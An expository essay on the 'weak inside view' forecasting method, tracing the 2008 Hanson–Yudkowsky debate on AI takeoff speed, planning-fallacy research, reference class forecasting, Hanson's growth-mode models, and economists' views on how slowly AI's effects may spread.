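# The weak inside view as a method of forecasting transformative technology

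## Inside view, outside view and the origin of the weak inside view

The weak inside view is a way of forecasting something that has no close precedent. The forecaster reasons about the causes at work and draws only loose conclusions about direction, such as that progress should speed up, without attaching a figure. The forecaster draws even these conclusions only when the arguments strongly favor one side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, coined the name in November 2008 during a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson held that forecasts of advanced AI should rest mainly on statistics of past cases and give little weight to the details of particular projects. Yudkowsky thought the past cases were too unlike what he wanted to forecast.

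Both men took their terms from the psychology of judgment, where researchers used them for smaller questions, such as when a committee would finish a textbook or a student would finish an essay. Most of the experimental evidence for forecasting from past cases concerns small tasks like these.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gave the definitions of the inside and outside views that Hanson later quoted. A forecaster taking the inside view concentrates on the plan for the case at hand, the obstacles to completing it, and scenarios of how the work will go. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and looks at the outcomes of a group of other cases, chosen because they resemble this one "in relevant respects". Psychologists call that group the reference class and the frequency of an outcome within it the base rate. The definition doesn't specify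 which respects are relevant, and forecasters can disagree about this for a long time.

Kahneman and Lovallo argued that managers tend to treat each problem as unique, which leads to two opposite errors. Managers are too cautious when they weigh a gamble alone, forgetting that it is one of many whose gains and losses will partly cancel. The second error, the only one that matters for the debate about AI, is that they are too optimistic about how a project will turn out because they start from the plan.

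### The textbook team

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had come across the distinction through a mistake of his own. He recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that in the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making. To write the textbook, he put together a team of teachers and psychology students, along with Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

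Kahneman next asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether the present team was better than those, and Fox rated it slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier, Fox's estimate had fallen in the same optimistic range as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast.

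The team talked it over for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight years to finish, and no school ever used it. By the time it was done, Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm.

Kahneman attributes the error partly to extrapolation. The team projected forward the pace of its first two chapters, which were easier than the rest and were written when commitment was highest. Its larger mistake was to make no allowance for events it could not list in advance, such as the divorces, illnesses and problems with the bureaucracy that followed. Each was improbable, but at least one such event was likely in a long project.

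Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the result "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. He says forecasters should start with the base rate, then adjust it for facts about the particular case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York City would start with the average for women there and revise upward on learning that her son plays center for his high school basketball team. In the textbook case, the adjustment would have made an already grim forecast slightly worse.

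### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had named the textbook team's mistake the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found little earlier research on the fallacy, and they tested it in five studies with university students, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

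The first study followed 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honors thesis. An interviewer asked each of them by telephone for a best estimate of the submission date, and for the dates if everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best estimate. Even the worst-case forecasts averaged only 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within them. These averages somewhat understate the delay, because they omit four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

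Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The students' forecasts, based on their own plans, therefore got the order of finishing roughly right, even though the predicted times were badly wrong overall.

A second study asked students to predict when they would finish everyday tasks, from laboratory reports to fixing a bicycle. They expected to finish their academic projects in 5.8 days and reported taking 10.7. On average they were 74% confident of finishing on time, but only 37% did. Buehler and colleagues told some students beforehand that the researchers would check the accuracy of the forecasts. This made no difference, so a wish to impress the experimenter does not seem to explain the optimism. Yudkowsky's post *Planning Fallacy* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which students named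 dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13% had finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third.

People often ignore their own record even when they know it. In the third of the 1994 studies, students thought aloud while forecasting when they would finish a school assignment. About 74% of their remarks concerned the future, nearly all of them plans in which the work went smoothly, and only 7% concerned past experience. When the researchers asked them to explain an earlier delay of their own, they gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to the task than those they gave for a friend's delay. Students who blame a late essay on a passing misfortune have no reason to expect the next one to be late.

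The fourth study tested ways to make the forecasts more accurate. 123 students did a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when they finished. One group only forecast when they would finish. A second group first recalled how far ahead of the deadline they usually finished such assignments. The third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit and described how that might happen.

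| Preparation before forecasting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in either direction (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself. Linking it to the present task removed the optimism, but the typical error stayed as large as before, because forecasts that had been too short now missed about equally often in both directions. Accounts of the outside view usually suggest a greater success than this. The students were also right not to simply copy their past record. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but this time they finished nearly three days before the one-week deadline and nearly five days before the two-week one, so a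 forecast from the base rate alone would have been far too pessimistic.

Two further experiments give stronger support for forecasting from past experience. *Planning, personality, and prediction* (Buehler and Griffin, 2003) is the original source for the first, which concerned Christmas shopping. In Yudkowsky's summary, one group of participants described in detail where, when and how they would shop, and expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only gave a date, which averaged four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so detailed planning made the forecasts earlier without making people finish sooner. In the second experiment, part of a cross-cultural study by Buehler and colleagues, Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline. They completed them one day before, which is also when they said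 they had usually finished similar work, so the base rate alone would have given the right forecast.

Yudkowsky drew a firm rule from results like these in his post, well before he argued for any limit to the outside view. For a project broadly like earlier ones, he advised asking how long those took and ignoring whatever seems special about the new one or, better still, asking an experienced outsider. The last of the 1994 studies gives some reason for caution about asking an outsider. Observers who predicted when another student would finish relied more on past performance than the students themselves had, but they overestimated the time needed instead of underestimating it.

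### Reference class forecasting

The most famous planning failures are large construction projects. Buehler and colleagues cite the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Psychology only partly explains such cases, since promoters may understate costs on purpose to win political approval.

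Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure for projects of this kind. Lovallo and Kahneman proposed it in 2003, and the Project Management Institute's paper *Planning for the planning fallacy* sets out the steps. The forecaster collects a sample of similar finished projects, works out the probability distribution of the quantity in question across that sample, and compares the new project with the distribution. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, simplified and applied the method. He and his colleagues compared the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects and used the differences to correct new estimates.

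Suppose engineers estimate that a tram line will cost £100 million, but the final costs of fifty earlier lines averaged 40% above their estimates. The corrected forecast is £140 million. A government can also use the spread of past overruns to choose how much risk to accept. If four in five of the earlier lines overran by 60% or less, a budget of £160 million has about an 80% chance of being enough. Neither calculation requires anyone to predict what might go wrong with this particular tram line.

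The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require knowing why past estimates were too low. It corrects for both self-deception and deliberate understatement, since both produce the same kind of error in the records. But it assumes that the new estimate is about as biased as the old ones. That may not hold, because a promoter who knows that officials will add 40% has a motive to start with a lower figure.

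Collins reports in *The outside view* that demand for rail projects is typically overestimated by 51%, and that officials have used Flyvbjerg's database in decisions on the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail line. Their use of it is little evidence that the corrected estimates are accurate. Testing that would require comparing corrected estimates with final costs on projects that weren't used to calculate the correction. For now, the case for the method rests on the size and regularity of past overruns. That case is good where there are many finished projects with recorded estimates, but there is no such record for the arrival of advanced AI.

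### The exchange of 2008

Hanson still applied the outside view to AI. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post of 20 June, Hanson (2008) quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's definitions and objected that almost everyone writing about a future "singularity", by which he meant a jump to a much faster rate of growth, imagined the details of how it might happen. He instead made a projection from earlier jumps in growth. Yudkowsky posted "The Outside View's Domain" on 21 June. The argument resumed in November, in the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. On 12 November Hanson described UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can "take over the world". On 13 and 15 November he compared it with the real team of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer behind the mouse, which had pursued a similar plan in the 1960s and had not come close to displacing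 anyone. He asked why a small AI project should do better. A post on 16 November listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky published "The Weak Inside View" on 18 November. Hanson summarized his own position the same day in "Setting the Stage", and the exchange continued into December.

Yudkowsky traced his post to a conversation at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson had proposed checking whether the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, because it had never occurred to him that his view of intelligence should yield numbers. Years earlier, he had extrapolated Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, to estimate when hardware would match the human brain. He had since decided that such dates meant little and had kept to qualitative predictions. He admitted in the post that he had come up with some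 of his reasons for this after reaching the conclusion.

The name "weak inside view" comes from Yudkowsky's division of the inside view into strong and weak forms. In the strong form, a forecaster calculates an exact result from parts that are each precisely understood, as engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. In the weak form, the forecaster also reasons from causes, but nobody understands the parts that well. The weak form therefore yields only qualitative conclusions, and only on questions with "lopsided support", where nearly all plausible versions of the causal story lead to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky kept the outside view for problems that closely resemble many earlier ones.

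Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that it would matter enormously. Their largest disagreement, according to Hanson in "Setting the Stage", was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

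In a comment on Yudkowsky (2010), *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson described the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum rather than separate methods. Forecasters nearer the outside end use categories based on surface features whose value is widely known, while those nearer the inside end use more internal categories and longer chains of inference. Hanson wanted to know how well grounded the categories Yudkowsky relied on, "intelligence" and "self-improving", were. He asked what those words leave out, why it is safe to leave it out in this case, and how other people's forecasts had fared when they used them.

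## Hanson's case for forecasting from past cases

Hanson accepted that people could reason about the causes of advanced AI, and he did so himself. But he complained that they trusted such reasoning too much, especially when they used it to trace a single project to a dramatic end. In *Outside View of Singularity* he wrote that people forget "how quickly errors accumulate when reasoning about details".

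Suppose a forecast needs ten things to happen, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Small errors also compound. If the true figure for each step is 85%, the chance of all ten falls to about 20%. A forecaster who is five percentage points too optimistic at every step, which would be hard to notice, therefore gives the whole forecast nearly twice its true probability.

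This multiplication is right only when the forecast needs every step. If three independent routes lead to the same result and each has a 35% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 73%. A broad claim, such as that machines will someday do most human work, can come true in many ways. Hanson was mainly attacking the narrower claim that one AI in a basement might grow powerful enough within a few weeks to take over the world. That would require one project to get far ahead very fast without anyone copying or stopping it, so the argument from accumulating error counts heavily against this claim.

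Hanson also suspected that insiders favor detailed reasoning because it lets them show what they know, which a base rate doesn't, so they continue with it even after someone warns them that the outside view works better. They then explain why the present case is exceptional, as enthusiasts did in the late 1990s when they said that the old rules didn't apply to the internet economy. Hanson expected similar excuses about AI and recommended "an open mind, but a wary open mind". That is good advice about how much evidence to demand, but it can't settle whether a particular excuse is true. Hanson's own history of growth includes at least two occasions, the arrivals of farming and of industry, when the old rules did stop applying.

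### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson illustrated these doubts with the story of UberTool, an imaginary company that would improve its tools until it could take over the world. He asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists reviewing the company's plan. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid one another in a circle, and when the circle is short and the aid is strong, they may all improve together very quickly. UberTool believes it has found such a set of tools. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

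Hanson pointed out, in the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Because the possible gains were so big, even a tiny chance of success might justify investing in UberTool, but he asked what would convince an investor that the chance was even that high.

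Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he foresaw in some detail what those tools would look like. His team then made many of them, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. An investor judging the plan by its details would have found it hard to fault, since the team was working with what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century and its leader understood that invention better than almost anyone. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

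Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have helped Engelbart. He thought that even traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. One team's plan is likely to leave out this requirement because the team can't predict what the improvements will be.

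Engelbart's failure is a single case that Hanson chose himself, so it can't establish a base rate. Hanson also acknowledged that Engelbart had never suggested his team might take over the world. The case is more useful for testing the argument that a small AI project could take off because it had tight feedback and a head start in a very general technology. Engelbart had both, and anyone who had relied on them to predict his success would have been wrong. Hanson could think of small teams that had suddenly gained disproportionate power, but none that had done so through tools that rapidly improved one another. However, people made the improvements in Engelbart's laboratory, at the speed of human thought, and Yudkowsky thought this difference from an AI project explained the failure.

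### The growth-mode projection

Hanson offered a history of growth in place of stories about projects. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early version he sent to an online mailing list in June 1998, suggested that the world economy, then doubling every 15 years, might within about 50 years enter a mode in which it doubled every one month to four years. The full argument is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000). In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called the paper the main attempt he knew of to ask whether a still faster mode might follow the present one.

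Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two. For earlier periods, the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred production from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest of De Long's figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence. For the time before humans, he used fossils. The mass of the largest animal had doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the two-thirds power of body volume had doubled about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, since 1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34.

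He then fitted the production figures with a sum of exponential curves. Each curve doubles at its own fixed rate, and the faster ones start so small that they make no visible difference until late. The doubling times were about 230,000 years for hunters, 860 for farmers and 15 for industry. Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 148 from brains to hunters, 267 from hunters to farmers, and 57 from farmers to industry.

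If the next speed-up is like one of the past ones, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to 37, 20 or 96 days. In 2008 Hanson forecast shorter times, of "a week to a month".

The difference seems to come from a second model, which Hanson preferred. Economists often combine two quantities x and y with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is large, the total switches abruptly to the larger quantity, and when a is close to zero, the switch is very gradual. Hanson fitted a to the data for each transition. For the arrival of farming it was 2.4, a sharp change, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, a change so slow that industry's contribution would not overtake the older economy's until 2020. In this model, the 15-year doubling time is a temporary figure from the middle of the transition.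 The underlying doubling time of industry is 6.3 years, and the next speed-up starts from that rate.

| Past transition | Speed-up, first model | Next doubling time, from 15 years | Speed-up, preferred model | Next doubling time, from 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunters | 148 times | 37 days | 152 times | 15 days |
| Hunters to farmers | 267 times | 20 days | 246 times | 9 days |
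| Farmers to industry | 57 times | 96 days | 144 times | 16 days |

Hanson's 2008 article for engineers, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, gave the past speed-ups as between 60 and 250 times and the present doubling time as about 15 years. Another speed-up of that size would bring the doubling time down to between 22 and 91 days. Starting from six years instead gives 9 to 37 days, which is close to his "a week to a month", so he probably used the six-year figure. In his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he had written that the economy was still slowly approaching a real industrial doubling time of about six years, 150 times faster than farming. If he got the phrase this way, he was mixing his two models, because the speed-up of 60 times comes from the 15-year figure.

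The forecast depends heavily on the choice of model, but the two models fit the data almost equally well. The preferred model had an average error of 1.7% and the first model 1.8%, with the same number of adjustable parameters. To fit that well, the first model needed an extra curve between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. If that curve was a real growth mode, the shift from farming to industry was two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times, and the next doubling time could be one year or even four. The range of possible doubling times therefore runs from nine days to four years. Most of the precision in the preferred model's result, which Hanson called "remarkably precise", came from choosing that model.

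The date of the next transition is even vaguer. Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In IEEE Spectrum, he counted nine doublings for the hunting economy, seven for farming and already ten for industry, so a transition looked overdue. If industry instead lasted for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains had, the transition would come around 2075. The dates in the earlier paper range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model, the counting method and the past mode used for comparison.

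Hanson tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the following century. The first model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020, although its estimate of the underlying doubling time was almost the same as with the full record. Hanson concluded that the models were more reliable about growth rates than about timing. However, industrial growth was already well under way by 1900, so the test checks whether the models can continue an existing growth mode, not whether they can predict one that hasn't begun, as the AI forecast requires.

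In one of Hanson's illustrations, a new mode begins to affect growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson was tentative about these figures. During the 2008 debate he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he described the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras as pretty poor, and those eras supply two of the three speed-ups.

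Hanson used past cases to estimate the size and approximate date of the next transition. They didn't show what would cause it, so he used causal reasoning from economic theory to identify what might. Improving one part of a system usually does little for the whole, so a breakthrough in one small sector can't transform the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of US output. Wages, by contrast, were about two thirds of all income in rich countries. Machines that could do most human mental work would therefore affect nearly everything, and factories could make them much faster than people can raise and educate children. The machines' cost would also fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Hanson thought the most likely way to get them within a century was to scan human brains and run detailed copies on computers.

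### Early and late adopters

Each new growth mode began with a small group. Humans displaced most of their ape rivals, and farmers displaced many hunters, but Britain gained only a modest lead over the rest of Western Europe by industrializing first. Hanson saw a trend toward smaller advantages for the group that started each mode, and proposed three causes.

The number of generations per doubling time has fallen. At 25 years per generation, a doubling time of 230,000 years spans about 9,200 generations, one of 860 years about 34, and one of 15 years less than one. If rivals take some fixed fraction of a doubling time to catch up, pioneers have had fewer generations in which to outbreed them. People have also become better at sharing information, so a discovery can spread without its discoverers replacing everyone else. Economies have become more interdependent too. Western Europe's countries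 traded and worked together closely enough to industrialize as a group, and their gains relative to outsiders were larger than Britain's gains relative to its neighbors. Hanson therefore expected "only a moderate amount of inequality" in the next transition.

Hanson later used the same thinking to list what lets one competitor pull far ahead. Leads tend to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices or when each win makes the next one easier, and small when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added another factor, how quickly a competitor can use its own output to improve further.

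AI could weaken at least two of Hanson's three causes. He admitted that the argument about generations would change if generations became shorter, and a computer program can copy itself in far less than 25 years. A reader of the 2008 post objected to the argument about information on the grounds that farming methods and industrial machines are hard to hide and usually easy to work out from the product, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Interdependence seems the strongest of the three, because a leader that has to buy from other firms passes some of its gains on to them. It would protect them less if the leading AI could soon make whatever it needed.

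### Forecasts of human-level AI

Hanson later applied the outside view to progress in AI research itself and got much later dates than the growth modes had suggested. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view in September 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. An interviewer recalled that Hanson had reached a similar figure in 2012 from AI researchers' estimates of their own progress. As a hypothetical example, if twenty years of work had covered a tenth of the distance to human-level AI, the remaining nine tenths would take another 180 years at the same pace.

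Hanson explained that the chance of an early surprise depended largely on how "lumpy" progress was, meaning how much of it came in a few large jumps. If the average estimate is two centuries and a single sudden discovery could complete the job at any time, the chance is about 0.5% each year, or 2.5% over five years, which may be enough to justify preparing now. If the job takes thousands of small advances, it will finish fairly close to the average date, and an early surprise is much less likely. Hanson favored the second picture. Research finds that most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives of each period, for example, got faster and more efficient fairly smoothly. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations.

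Citations are a doubtful measure for this purpose, because the number of researchers who used a paper may be a poor guide to how much it added to what machines could do. Hanson granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a larger jump than usual, but he thought computing had produced jumps of that size before. During earlier booms of excitement about AI, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations.

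To estimate how far AI still had to go, Hanson relied on people who had spent a long time in AI research, who he said uniformly thought they were not close. He did not accept their dates, though. They tended to answer 40 or 50 years when survey researchers asked about human-level AI, but roughly doubled that when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He took this as a sign that people are overconfident about abstract, distant events. The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the dates, and also a reason to be careful with the same experts' judgment of how far there is to go, which is itself an inside view and which the rest of Hanson's calculation depends on.

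In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short piece written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, Hanson put his median estimate for human-level AI at roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years. He recalled that striking demonstrations had persuaded him in 1983 that AI was close, and that he had left graduate school and spent nine years working on it. This time he looked at what the economy pays for. It paid far more for human workers than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share had always been very low and was rising very slowly.

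AI's share of income is a sensible check on hype because payments are harder to exaggerate than demonstrations. But if businesses take decades to make use of a new technology, as Hanson also believes, that share will stay low for decades after the ability exists, so it can't be used to predict when the ability will arrive. Progress has been fast since he wrote. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly every group of forecasters had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months.

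The 2150 estimate also fits poorly with Hanson's growth modes, which pointed to about 2075 or earlier. If human-level machines will start the next mode, both dates can't be the best guess. They differ because Hanson based the earlier date on the history of economic growth and the later one on the history of AI. Whichever date was right, he expected very rapid change once the machines arrived. He noted that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The economy can't double that quickly now because it also needs people, who take decades to raise. If factories could make the workers too, the economy could double every few months.

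### The slow-diffusion argument

Until then, Hanson expects AI to affect the economy slowly. He was already making this argument in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), where he observed that production needs many inputs, including land, energy, skilled people and regulatory approval. When one becomes much cheaper, the others become bottlenecks. For instance, if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, consumers would still have to pay for its delivery, which then made up most of the price.

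For example, if a job has ten stages that take equal time and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the job goes ten times as fast. No further improvement in those nine stages can make it any faster, but automating the last stage removes the limit. So Hanson can expect slow change for a long time and then very fast change without contradicting himself.

His 1998 essay put the condition for fast growth into an equation. Let s be the share of capital that goes into making more capital, and A the yearly return, to everyone, on the worst project that investors fund. Let p be the rate at which people discount the future, a their aversion to risk, n the growth rate of population and i the share of a project's return that goes to its investor. People will then supply the capital only if

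A = (p − an) / (i − as).

For 1995, Hanson used p = 3%, a = 1, n = 1.4%, i = 50% and s = 34%, though he admitted that his value for i was somewhat arbitrary. These values give A = 10% and economic growth of s times A, or 3.4% a year. For growth of about 14%, s would have to rise to 45% and A to 32%, so even the least attractive funded project would have to return 32% a year. A technology that makes only some projects far more profitable doesn't meet this condition, because investors still fund the others. Hanson doubted that any single technology could meet it quickly, but he thought that all new technologies together might do so in about a century and a half.

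Hanson returned to the subject in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on Overcoming Bias. GPT here means general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. The post appears to date from 2025, since readers' comments discuss the AI 2027 scenario and value OpenAI at $300 billion. Hanson argued that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect, because businesses had to reorganize their work and build up other equipment and skills around them. Economists had said the same about the internet during the 1990s boom, and he thought they had largely been right. He expected AI to take decades to noticeably change economic growth or the share of people who work. He also wrote that since 1900, stock prices and enthusiasm for automation had risen and collapsed together in cycles that peaked around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the current boom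 to end soon.

Hanson said he was not following the technical details as closely as he had in the previous boom, and that he didn't need to. The method is appealing because the forecast doesn't change with every new product. For the same reason, a forecaster using it can miss evidence that the new technology differs from the old ones in a way that matters. Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, had argued that generative AI would spread faster than steam or electricity because people can get it over the internet and use it in ordinary language. Hanson replied that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many businesses had found it quite hard.

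One reader made a stronger objection, that AI could do much of the reorganizing itself. A steam engine couldn't redesign the factory around it, but if an AI can, then reorganizing, the slowest part of the earlier transitions, may speed up along with the technology. Overcoming Bias displays comments without names, but Hanson apparently replied that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task" and wouldn't be anytime soon. This answer rests on what present systems can do, so here even the slow-diffusion argument depends on the technical details he had set aside. He also seems to have replied that people in every earlier boom had promised cheap substitutes for human brains, and that he would bet on unemployment and AI's economic impact staying near their usual ranges to the end of the decade.

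Another of these replies noted that economic growth was no higher on average than before. That supports the case for slow diffusion but fits poorly with Hanson's preferred growth model, in which the economy should by then have been speeding up toward a doubling time of six years.

Several economists reached similar conclusions in 2026 while expecting much more of the technology. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article on AI and our economic future, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. He expects this to delay AI's effects but not prevent them. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks the rate could pass 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to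 double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 or 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be a very large change.

These forecasts are far from Hanson's date of 2150 for human-level AI. The slow-diffusion argument doesn't depend on that date, because someone who thinks human-level AI is close can still expect the economy to take decades to adjust. Many people in the AI industry disagree even with this. The disagreement between technologists and economists had persisted even when both sides had incentives to find common ground. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (*Asterisk*, 2026) traced it to what each side believed before looking at AI.

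The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a related case under the name "AI as Normal Technology". Like Hanson, they think AI's effects are best understood by comparison with earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs would become radically different. He said the comparison holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, which was the possibility Yudkowsky had been writing about in 2008.

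## Yudkowsky's case for the weak inside view

Yudkowsky accepted some forecasting from past cases. In his post of 18 November he said he wouldn't bet against someone who saw that chips had improved steadily up to 2008 and continued the curve to 2015. He objected to continuing a curve after something had replaced the process that produced it. Self-improving AI would take over from the human engineers and scientists who produce most trends in technology, and he wanted a method that would still work after that.

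### Three kinds of problem

In that post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the choice of forecasting method depends on what the forecaster knows. The strong inside view requires every part to be precisely predictable, as with moon rockets and computer chips. Engineers can check that a chip will work before anyone makes it, because each transistor will behave as transistors did in earlier tests and the rules for combining them are exact. They can do this even for a new chip design, as long as all its parts are familiar.

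The outside view suits tasks that are causally similar to many earlier ones, such as writing a textbook. The same sorts of causes delay every team, so the record of earlier teams helps predict how long the next one will take. The outside view therefore also depends on causes. It works when they stay the same, even if the forecaster doesn't know what they are.

Yudkowsky kept the weak inside view for problems whose parts nobody understands precisely and whose causes have changed too much for earlier cases to be a good guide. He recommended it only as the best anyone can do with such problems.

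Reasoning from causes also draws on experience. In a reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined predicting what would happen to Socrates after he drank hemlock. Someone who has watched other people die from drinking it can predict that Socrates will die too. A chemist who has never seen anyone drink it can use past observations of molecules to reach the same answer, by working out how the poison will act where nerves meet muscles. Yudkowsky argued that causal models can cover something unprecedented if it consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement. His own forecasts had weaker support than the chemist's, because chemists know far more about molecules than anyone knew about the parts of an artificial mind, so he expected only a weak conclusion.

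An obvious weakness of the scheme is that anyone who dislikes a base rate can call the present case new. The planning fallacy experiments showed that students do this without noticing in estimating how long an essay will take. Yudkowsky's condition is stricter than novelty because it requires the causes themselves to have changed. A software manager may have unusually good programmers, but they will still get ill and misunderstand their instructions, so the record of late software projects still applies.

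### The method in steps

Yudkowsky never set out the weak inside view as a procedure, but his examples follow a consistent order:

1. Find the trend that a forecaster would otherwise extend.
2. Name its causal generator, the underlying process that has been producing it.
3. Ask whether that process will change during the period of the forecast. If it won't, extend the trend.
4. If it will, work out the effect under each plausible account of the causes, and check that support for one direction is lopsided.
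5. State only that direction. If the accounts disagree, make no forecast.

He explained the third step in terms of levels, where causes at level N − 1 produce a pattern at level N. He distrusted any forecast that extended the pattern past a change in those causes without describing the causes themselves. Whether a pattern is "surface" or "deep" therefore depends on which changes the forecast has to span. Moore's law was deep enough for a forecast from 2008 to 2015, when human engineers would still be designing the chips, but too shallow for a forecast that extended to a time when machines designed them. A pattern can also end without a change in its causes. He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in how the housing market worked.

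*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a precedent for this warning from economics. The Phillips curve described a trade-off in which lower unemployment came with higher inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas observed that the data came from a time when the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment further, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. The curve was the pattern at level N, and people's expectations were among the causes at level N − 1. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model things that policy doesn't change, such as preferences and technology.

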